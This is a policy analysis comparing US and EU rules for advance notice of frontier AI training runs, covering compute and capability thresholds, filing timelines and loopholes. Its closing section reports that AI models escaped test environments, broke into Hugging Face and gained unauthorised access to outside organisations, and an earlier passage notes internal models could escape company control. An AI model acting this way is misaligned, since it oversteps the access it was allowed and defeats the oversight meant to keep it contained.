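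The pressure helps with warning time in one way, by making the large American developers more likely to take part than they would be in a purely voluntary scheme. This reduces the first gap that the Congressional Research Service identified.

### Models reviewed so far

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest known case of a model going through the voluntary review. On 2 September Altman called the review a "productive process" in a public interview with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Astra was then close to release and was the first model OpenAI had placed at its own "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

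Neither OpenAI nor the government has published when the review started. Astra came out by 9 September, so a full 30-day review ending at its release would have begun between 4 and 10 August, within a week of when the companies first saw the final framework. The government therefore either started almost immediately, started before the rules were final, or had less than the full 30 days.

OpenAI showed officials its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before the model's limited release, as Fortune (2026) reported. The framework was not completed until more than a month later. American officials probably also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's other September models, since a senior official described testing before foreign access as the policy for every new frontier model. Whether those tests took place under the framework is unknown.

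Responsibility for federal AI policy shifted again on 4 October, when Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task Force* (2026). The week before, Trump had announced that leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Gold (2026) reported two weeks later, in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, that the task force was concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. That approach could put more pressure on developers without any change to the order.

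### A trigger based on capability

The 2026 order covers models based on a measured skill. The 2023 order instead required developers to notify the government before training models with very large amounts of computing power, but did not encourage them to share the models. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* draws this contrast.

A capability trigger does not rely on compute as a proxy for danger. Suppose one developer uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a video generator, and another uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that specializes in finding software flaws. A cyber benchmark would cover only the second model, which is more dangerous, while a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only the first. Officials can also rerun the benchmark after more post-training, which may make a model much better at hacking while adding little to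 its training compute.

The disadvantage is that officials must wait for a model to test. A long run on one of the largest clusters passes 10^26 FLOP within days, when the model can do almost nothing of interest. Officials could test checkpoints as training goes on, but a model that has only learned to predict text is a poor agent, and much of its skill at long attacks may come from post-training. A low score for an early checkpoint would therefore mean little, although a high score would be a serious warning.

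Scores also depend on test conditions. AISI's results changed so much with the token budget that the same model could fall below a threshold under one limit and above it under another. In May, before Trump signed the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the White House to select developers for review instead of individual models. It argued that the abilities of today's systems come from a combination of the underlying model, the computing power behind it and the "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. Under this approach, every major model from a listed company would qualify for review without a test, and the government could ask about it before training, but the list would miss new developers until someone added them.

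A developer knows in advance whether a published compute threshold applies to its model, but with a classified benchmark it has to ask. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well or badly on them, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the NSA chose a sensible threshold. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet the designation in the order's text, whereas a compute threshold applies regardless of the type of danger.

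The two triggers could work in sequence. Officials could learn from a compute-based notice which developer to call and roughly when, then apply the benchmark once there was a model worth testing. Heim and Koessler likewise see compute as a first filter. The 2026 order has no such first step, so officials may not know a model exists until its developer comes forward.

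## The 2023 US order on reporting planned training runs

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to make companies report large training runs, including planned ones. The department assigned this work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is best known for export controls. BIS carried out one compulsory survey and proposed a permanent rule, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

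### What companies had to report

The duty covered companies developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" and those that had shown an intent to develop one. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text of the order, defines this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

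Companies had to tell the government "on an ongoing basis" about any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how they guarded those weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer.

The order also required companies to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Officials would therefore have received early notice of training and, later, some evidence of what the model could do through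 the same reporting channel. But that evidence came from the company's own tests, and the order gave officials no access to the model. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the companies had agreed on the categories to test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Officials could not have been sure that two companies' tests were equally hard.

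The order also required any company, other organisation or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if they had no plan to train a model on it.

Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed such a rule in January 2024 but never made it final, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The order's reporting requirements did not cover foreign companies training abroad on their own chips.

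### The thresholds

Since a company cannot judge a model's capabilities before training it, the order set interim thresholds based on computing power. The Commerce Department was to replace these and keep the new ones up to date. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. It also applied to any computing cluster that was in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

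The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, and far more organisations could reach it. At 40% of peak speed, 100 H100 chips would perform 10^23 operations in about 29 days, and a well-funded university laboratory can rent that many chips. Reaching the general threshold in the same time would take 100,000 chips, which is roughly the size of the smallest cluster the order covered. A developer with half as many chips could reach the threshold in about two months, and would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

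BIS changed some of these conditions in its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, so that a company could not avoid reporting by spreading its chips over several linked buildings. It excluded "sparsity", a hardware feature that skips some calculations and can double a chip's advertised speed, when measuring computing speed. It also planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

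The cluster threshold was open to dispute even for the largest clusters. In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 had a peak of about 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 1% below the threshold, but its peak in the faster 8-bit format was well above it. Neither the order nor the proposal specifies the number format. Both count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which suggests that exceeding the threshold in the faster format was enough, but a company reluctant to report could have disputed this.

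The proposal also counted computation per training run, whereas the order counted it per model. Its definition of training included both pretraining and reinforcement learning but left unclear whether a developer should add the two together. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining a model and another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The model passes 10^26 under the order's count, but under the proposal the developer could argue that it had conducted two separate runs, each below 10^26. This gap mattered little in 2024, when pretraining took most of the computation, but it would have become serious as developers moved more of their computing to post-training.

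In another respect the proposal was broader than the order, because it covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, whether or not the model met the definition of a dual-use foundation model. This design is better for early warning, despite the extra false alarms, because a company can tell before training whether it has to file.

### A defence-supply law used for AI

Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. The president can obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when administering the Act calls for it, and can also require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The same provision expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the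 national defence. Earlier orders had delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it to BIS.

The Act suited the purpose because it already gave the government the power to compel answers, and BIS had long used that power to survey defence suppliers about their staff, finances, production and supply chains. BIS also may not publish the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. Training plans are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so a company would have been much warier of an ordinary public filing.

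BIS had to connect the reports to defence, and its proposal did so at length. Makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, intelligence equipment and security software already use AI models, so the government needs to know how many American companies are building the most capable ones, and whether to encourage more. BIS wanted to ask about training and safety tests because unreliable models could cause accidents in military equipment, and about cybersecurity because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. It also argued that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons, and that officials could judge the investment this required only if they knew about any dangerous capabilities the developers had found.

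ARI reported that some Republicans in Congress objected to this as a flawed application of the law. On this view, Congress wrote the Act to keep factories producing what the armed forces need, and Biden was using it to supervise the safety of a commercial product. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, gave the critics some support by describing an aim that suits a product safety regulator and has little to do with military supply. He told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public".

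Officials replied that the rule continued BIS's usual work. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, said in BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that it would build on the bureau's long history of surveying the defence industry. The Act supports this reply, because it defines national defence to include homeland security, and its information clause gives the president much discretion. The reporting duty also gave BIS no power to approve, delay or stop a training run.

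The reply is persuasive for questions about who is building large models and clusters, which amount to a survey of industrial capacity. It is less persuasive for indefinite quarterly reporting that extended to a model's ability to replicate itself. Congress wrote the clause so broadly that a court might well have accepted both, but the repeal came before there was a final rule to challenge.

### The survey and the proposed rule

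BIS issued its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. The survey was mandatory for companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Very little is known about the answers, because the Act keeps them confidential and BIS neither named the companies nor summarised their replies in the proposal. BIS later called the exercise a "pilot survey".

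One estimate in the proposal may draw on the survey answers. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology companies, were above the thresholds for models and clusters. The range is strangely wide, given that BIS had surveyed the industry more than seven months earlier. BIS may have kept it vague to protect the companies' answers, or it may still have been unsure after the survey. The lower end fits the proposal's statement that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", for which BIS cited an April 2024 study by Epoch AI.

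BIS released the proposal on 9 September 2024 and published it formally two days later, with comments due by 11 October. On the 15th of January, April, July and October each year, a company would have had to email BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would have applied to acquiring or developing a large computing cluster. The duty would have covered American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States.

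After a company emailed its notification, BIS would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to answer any requests for clarification. BIS set itself no deadline for sending the questions. Even if it sent them on the day a notification arrived, it might not receive details of the run for a month.

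A company that had reported once would have had to keep filing. If it had nothing to report, it would have had to confirm this each quarter until it had done so seven times in a row. These confirmations would have been useful to officials as forecasts, because a leading developer would have been stating that it planned no large run in the next six months. A company that had never reported would not have had to confirm that it had nothing to report, so BIS could not have told whether a newcomer had no plans or had failed to report them.

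BIS expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. This is a trivial cost for a company spending many millions of dollars on a single run.

The cluster reports could have given the longest warning. The largest sites take up to two years to build, and the proposal covered "developing" a cluster as well as acquiring one. If developing includes construction, BIS would have learned about some sites more than a year before anyone could train on them. The reports would also have identified who controlled the chips and how fast they were, which satellite images don't show. They could have revealed clusters inside shared data centres, which are hard to identify from above. But officials could not have learned from a cluster report what the owner would train,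 or whether it would train anything.

### How much notice the rule would have given

The length of the notice depended on when in the quarter a run fell. The proposal is slightly inconsistent about how far ahead companies had to look. Its introduction refers to activities planned for the six months "following the quarter", which for the April filing would end on 30 September. In the text of the rule, which would have been binding, the six months run from the notification, and the example given is an April filing that covers everything planned until 15 October. The introduction's wording would give about two weeks less notice of runs planned well in advance.

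Any company that plans a run at least six months ahead gives BIS between three and six months' notice, depending on the start date. A run planned for 14 October falls just inside the period covered by the 15 April filing, so BIS learns of it six months before it starts. If the start date is 16 October, the run falls just outside that period, and BIS learns of it on 15 July, three months before the start. The average notice is four and a half months if start dates fall evenly through the year.

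BIS learns of a run much later when the company decides on it suddenly. If a company decides on a run and starts it on 16 April, the day after a filing, BIS first hears of it on 15 July, the day a 90-day run would finish.

The table gives the earliest and latest dates on which BIS could first learn of a run, depending on how far in advance the company decides on it. These dates apply if the company files on the due date and reports honestly.

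| Time from decision to start | Earliest first report | Latest first report |
|---|---|---|
| None | On the day training starts | 3 months after the start |
| 1 month | 1 month before | 2 months after |
| 2 months | 2 months before | 1 month after |
| 3 months | 3 months before | On the day training starts |
| 4 months | 4 months before | 1 month before |
| 6 months or more | 6 months before | 3 months before |

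BIS has only about a one-in-three chance of learning about a training run before it starts if the company plans it one month ahead, but it always learns beforehand if the company plans at least three months ahead.

Companies training the largest models of 2024 probably belonged towards the bottom of the table, because they had to secure tens of thousands of chips long before using them. Shorter planning periods become more likely as clusters grow. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations could take as little as two weeks at one of the largest sites of late 2026. A developer with spare chips could decide on such a run, complete it and begin post-training between two filings.

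Another weakness was that the proposal did not define "plans". A company still choosing between a run of 8 × 10^25 operations and one of 2 × 10^26 could argue that it did not yet plan to pass the threshold. If it chose the larger run the day after a filing date, it could wait three months to report it. An honest company might also change a firm plan, and BIS might not learn of the change until the next quarter.

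More frequent filing would have fixed much of this. If companies look H months ahead and file every T months, they report a well-planned run between H − T and H months before it starts, and a sudden one at most T months after it starts. Monthly filing with the same six-month horizon would have given five to six months' notice of well-planned runs, and no run would have gone unreported for more than a month after it started. BIS had not settled how often companies should file and asked for comments on the question. A short email each month would have added little work, particularly if BIS sent its detailed questions only when something had changed.

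The quarterly schedule suited training plans better than test results, because a newly discovered danger often cannot wait the few weeks that a training plan usually can. If a company found a dangerous capability in late April and released the model in June, BIS might not learn of the finding until after the July filing, unless the company was still answering earlier questions from BIS. In its comment on the proposal, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called the quarterly reports a good first step but argued that such a snapshot had "limited utility without additional context". It wanted companies to report unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it.

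### The repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The same day, the White House froze new regulations until the new administration had reviewed them. Later that week, Trump ordered officials to suspend or revoke any measures taken under Biden's order that did not help to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

The repeal removed the interim thresholds and the instruction for Commerce to require reports. The proposed rule had never taken effect. It would have required surveyed companies to report anything that had changed since they answered, which suggests that they had no regular duty to do so before then. In practice, the American system of advance notification may have consisted of one round of questions in early 2024.

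The repeal did not affect the Defense Production Act, and the new administration could have used the same power to send out another survey. But a duty that rests on an executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it, however strong the law behind it. The US testing institute also remained, because NIST had set it up under older Commerce Department powers, so voluntary testing continued after compulsory notification ended.

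ARI predicted that the rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form, but BIS did not immediately remove it from its agenda. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced a list of planned regulations that September, which still had the reporting rule at the "final rule stage". This is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish it, since such lists can carry old entries for years. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 financial year lists three main actions for BIS, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones, but not the reporting rule. No notice of a formal withdrawal has come to light, so the proposal may still be pending, but companies have nothing to file either way.

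### Runs the duty could have caught

When Biden signed the order, 10^26 operations was well above the computation used to train any known model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about a fifth of that. The threshold was meant for the next generation of models. xAI released Grok 3, the first model clearly above the threshold, on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the repeal ended the reporting duty. Epoch AI estimates that its training used well over 10^26 operations. Elon Musk had announced in early January that pretraining was complete, so most of the computation took place while the order was still in force. The estimate is also consistent with xAI's hardware, since Colossus 1 as it stood in September 2024, running at 40% of peak, could have performed about 4 × 10^26 operations by the start of January.

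OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released ten days after Grok 3, probably passed the threshold too, but OpenAI has published no figure and outside estimates are less certain. The duty therefore applied to at least one run and probably two, although other companies may have had large runs that they never made public.

BIS was poorly placed to learn of Grok 3's training run in advance. If pretraining took about three months, it began around the start of October 2024, eight months after the survey. xAI could have reported the run in the survey only if it had received one and had already planned that far ahead. Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October. Even if BIS had finished the rule at record speed, the first realistic filing date was 15 January 2025, after pretraining had ended and five days before the repeal. If the rule had been in force from the start of 2024 and xAI had settled its plans by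 the spring, BIS would have learned of the run on 15 April, about five and a half months before it began.

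## The EU AI Act's notification duty

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission of their most capable general-purpose models, in some cases before training begins. The notices go to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The duty is part of a law passed by the EU's legislature, so no single leader can revoke it the way Trump revoked Biden's order.

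### Models with systemic risk

The duty covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a web page with the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a model to enter this class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The second is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

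A growing number of models exceed the compute threshold. The European Commission has to amend the threshold when technical progress makes it out of date, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review". Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would relieve many smaller developers of the duty. It would hardly affect early notice of the largest runs, because a developer planning to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP knows in advance that it will pass either threshold.

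Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after a model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* contains the Act's recital on this procedure, one of the numbered opening paragraphs that explain the law's purpose. It says early notice lets the AI Office anticipate which models are coming to market and lets providers start talking to the office early. Early notice matters most for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because the rules are harder to apply once anyone can download the model. The duty therefore also covers open-source models with systemic risk. In this respect the Act is broader than the American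 framework of August 2026, which reportedly covers only closed-source models. A Chinese company that offers an open-weight model for download in the EU must notify the Commission if the model is above the threshold.

### How developers count computation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain how to measure a model against the threshold. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

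As a general rule, a provider counts all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters. If a provider uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the duty applies. The American proposal of 2024 left this point unclear.

Providers also count the computation they use to generate private training data, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. By the same logic, the computation used for a model's many attempts at a task during reinforcement learning should count even when most of them fail, although the guidelines do not mention this case.

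Under the guidelines, an operation counts the same whether the chip performs it in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by choosing a less precise format. The American order did not specify how to count operations in different number formats.

Providers can leave out some large amounts of computation:

- tests of the model, including red-teaming
- failed experiments, and research that helps only by teaching the staff something
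- the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer transfers to a smaller one, a technique called distillation

The last exclusion could be important. A developer might train a parent model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, then use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to distil it into a smaller model that is nearly as good at some tasks. The smaller model would be below the threshold. If the developer never offered the parent model in the EU, the Commission might not be notified of either model.

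A provider can estimate its total training compute either from its use of chips or from the size of the model and its training data. The estimate must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a run that ends just over the 10^25 threshold. Under the guidelines, providers whose estimates fall below the threshold should keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life.

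### Whether notice is due before training

Article 52 does not quite settle whether a provider has to give notice before a run begins. It applies where a model "meets the condition", and a developer could argue that a model nobody has started to train cannot do so. On this narrow reading, the words "will be met" cover only a run that is under way and on course to reach the threshold. Recital 112 is compatible with this reading, since it states only that providers can know whether a model will reach the threshold "before the training is completed".

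The recital's reasoning supports an earlier date, though. Providers can know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold, because training takes considerable planning and they allocate computing resources beforehand. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should therefore estimate the total before starting the large pretraining run and, if the estimate is above the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. A transitional rule in the guidelines also supports the earlier date. If, on 2 August 2025, providers were only planning to train such a model and meant to put it on the market, the Commission expected them to notify it within two weeks of that day.

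Under the Commission's interpretation, which the wording of the Act permits, the duty can apply before training starts. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says, slightly more cautiously, that a provider may have to notify before training is complete. But no rule requires the notice to arrive before the run begins. A provider that makes its estimate the day before training starts has 14 days to notify, so the run may have been going for nearly two weeks by the deadline.

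The table shows several cases, with training starting on day 0. A cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips crosses the threshold on day 3, and one of the largest sites of 2026 crosses it within hours.

| What the provider does | Day it knows | Last day for notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves chips and estimates the total three months ahead | −90 | −76 |
| Makes its estimate two weeks ahead | −14 | 0 |
| Makes its estimate the day before | −1 | 13 |
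| Waits until the run crosses 10^25, on a cluster of 100,000 chips | 3 | 17 |
| Waits until the run crosses 10^25, at one of the largest sites | 0 | 14 |
| Stays below 10^25 in pretraining, then on day 100 plans post-training that will cross it | 100 | 114 |

The two readings differ by only a few days if the provider decides late, but by about three months if it plans well ahead. A notice on day 17 could come early or late in the run, depending on the run's size. On the 100,000-chip cluster, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be 12% complete by then, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would be 59% complete. At Stargate Abilene, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would take only about 14 days, so a provider that waited until the run crossed the threshold could notify the Commission just as pretraining ended.

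A developer of a very large model would struggle to justify delaying notification. A developer that has reserved 100,000 H100s for three months has enough computing power for about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 30 times the threshold, and cannot plausibly claim to be unaware that the run will pass it. Under the guidelines, the duty applies if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold. Real uncertainty arises only for runs planned close to the threshold, and those runs matter least for warning of the most capable models.

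Outsiders would struggle to prove when a company knew that its model would meet the threshold. The recital links that knowledge to the allocation of chips, but a company may reserve chips for several possible projects and decide late which to pursue. The Commission could check the date only by demanding internal plans and budgets, probably long after the notice would have been useful.

The American proposal's quarterly filings suited well-planned runs better than sudden ones. The European deadline instead depends on when the provider knows that a run will cross or has crossed the threshold, so the Commission should hear of a sudden run within 14 days of the crossing at the latest. The Act guarantees no minimum notice for well-planned runs, because a provider can shorten the notice by delaying its estimate or by being slow to admit what it knows.

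### What the notice contains

The notice can be very short. Under the guidelines, the provider should give the estimated training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how it arrived at the estimate. The notice need not include the dates of the run, the location of the cluster, the planned release date, or the capabilities the provider expects the model to have. BIS planned to ask American companies about several of these.

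An official who receives such a notice therefore learns that a large model is coming and roughly how large it is. To estimate the timing, the official has to ask the company or combine the reported size with outside estimates of the company's clusters. The AI Office encourages informal cooperation during training, which could supply much of what the notice leaves out, but this depends on the company.

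A provider that objects to the classification has to tell the Commission much more. It can argue in its notice that the model, despite exceeding the threshold, exceptionally presents no systemic risk. It would usually try to show that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. The Commission wants this supported by actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding the number of parameters, the training methods, the amount of data and the tools the model is expected to use. The Commission may therefore receive its most detailed early forecasts about models that their developers consider unremarkable.

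The provider bears the burden of proof, and objecting does not suspend its duties. It cannot base its objection on safeguards, since the Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs supervision. But the comparison with the most advanced models changes as those models improve. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 can point out that Grok 4 took about 25 times as much compute, and the Commission has said it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end for that model. The provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially.

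The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The model may have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP but prove as capable as the leading models, or its provider may have failed to notify the Commission when required. A provider that fails to notify may also be fined. Designation is a useful correction, but it gives no early warning, because officials must first learn that the model exists and have some evidence of what it can do.

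Another problem is that the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model throughout its life. Suppose a company notifies the Commission of a run in January, releases an assistant based on it in June, and by December has used reinforcement learning to make the same base model much better at hacking. Under the guidelines, the December version is not a new model, so the company has no reason to file a second notice under Article 52, though it must keep its risk assessment up to date.

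Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Few companies currently modify other developers' models on that scale.

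### Documents and tests after the notice

Once a model is in the class, its provider must evaluate it (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories send the AI Office two main documents through a secure platform, which is described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

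The first document is a safety and security framework, which sets out how the company assesses risks in general and when it considers them acceptable. The code's July 2025 text requires a signatory to finalize its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, then give the AI Office a copy within five business days. A new developer that notified on day 17 of a run would have to finalize its framework by day 45 and send it to the AI Office within about a week. An established developer already has a framework from earlier models, so the AI Office may learn little from it about the new one.

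The second document, the model report, contains the results of the particular model's risk assessment and the developer's reasons for considering that model safe enough to release. The report is due at the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but the office can give a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days to deliver the full version if the developer supplies an interim report at once. The model report therefore gives officials details that the first notice lacks, but they may not receive it before the model is released.

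Under the code, developers should run lighter tests between the two documents, at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute or a stage of development. They should then do a full assessment before release. The guidelines likewise call for continuous assessment, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. These tests could give the developer months of warning about a dangerous capability, but the results do not automatically go to the AI Office as they come in. Officials would have to request them or rely on informal contact.

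Companies that have not signed the code must explain to the AI Office how they comply by other means, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Both give companies an incentive to sign.

### Models outside the duty

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Every model is in development before its release, so a literal reader could conclude that none of the duties applies until then. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, makes this argument and adds that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a company that has released nothing may not yet be a provider.

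Article 52 itself provides the strongest objection to the literal reading. If no duty could arise before release, it would make little sense to require notice once a provider knows that its model will pass the threshold, or to express the hope in recital 112 that notices will help the AI Office anticipate releases. The Commission told the journalist Joana Soares that providers' duties run from the start of the large pretraining run until the model's retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The same article quotes Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market.

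The two positions can be partly reconciled by considering the developer's intentions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* applies the notification duty to models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". On this view, the exemption protects experiments that a company does not intend to sell, while the duty applies from the start to a model intended for customers. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives a developer another reason to delay notification, because it can say, sometimes truthfully, that it has not yet decided whether to release the model. Anthropic, for example, decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of capabilities that the company could not have fully known about when training began.

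Internal use is a larger gap. The guidelines count it as placing a model on the market only if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a company runs internally to answer customers' support requests would count. A model that a company uses only to research its next model probably would not, even if it were the most capable in the world and staff used it for a year. It is unclear whether that model would count if it also wrote code for the company's products. A government would particularly want to know about such models, because they could speed up research, escape the company's control or be stolen before anyone outside the company knew of them.

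A developer can also avoid the duty by keeping a model out of the EU. If it clearly and unequivocally excludes distribution and use there, the Commission does not treat it as the model's provider, even if another company later builds the model into a product sold in the EU. That company becomes the provider instead, but by then the model is finished and on sale elsewhere. A developer that only delays its European launch is still covered, because it already intends to enter the EU market. Leading American companies want European customers, so they will probably rarely exclude the EU completely for their main products. Exclusion is more likely for specialised or restricted models, such as those built for one government's defence work.

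Even where the law clearly applies, the AI Office's small staff limits what it can do. The unit that evaluates these models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Those staff also have to assess frameworks and model reports, answer companies' arguments and follow up on incidents. If a notice contains only one number and a method, they have to ask several more questions before they can use it, and specialists have to interpret the answers. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but it still has far fewer people than the companies it supervises.

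### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for failing to notify. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that the Commission's power to evaluate models covers those not yet released, although Gori's doubts apply here too. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

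The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. More than 30 providers received requests, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. The Commission has not published the full list of recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, none of which concerns the timing of notices.

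Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Neither the list nor a count of notified models appeared to be public by early December 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many companies have notified the Commission, whether any did so before training, or how long before release they did so. A list of released models with the date of each notice would provide most of this information and reveal little of commercial value, since competitors would already know the models existed.

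The first serious challenge for the Act concerns incidents during model testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet. Soares reports that OpenAI also failed to file a report required by the Act on an earlier escape in May. A notice about training compute would not have warned officials of any of these events, but a company that does not report a known incident may be no more careful about reporting a planned training run.

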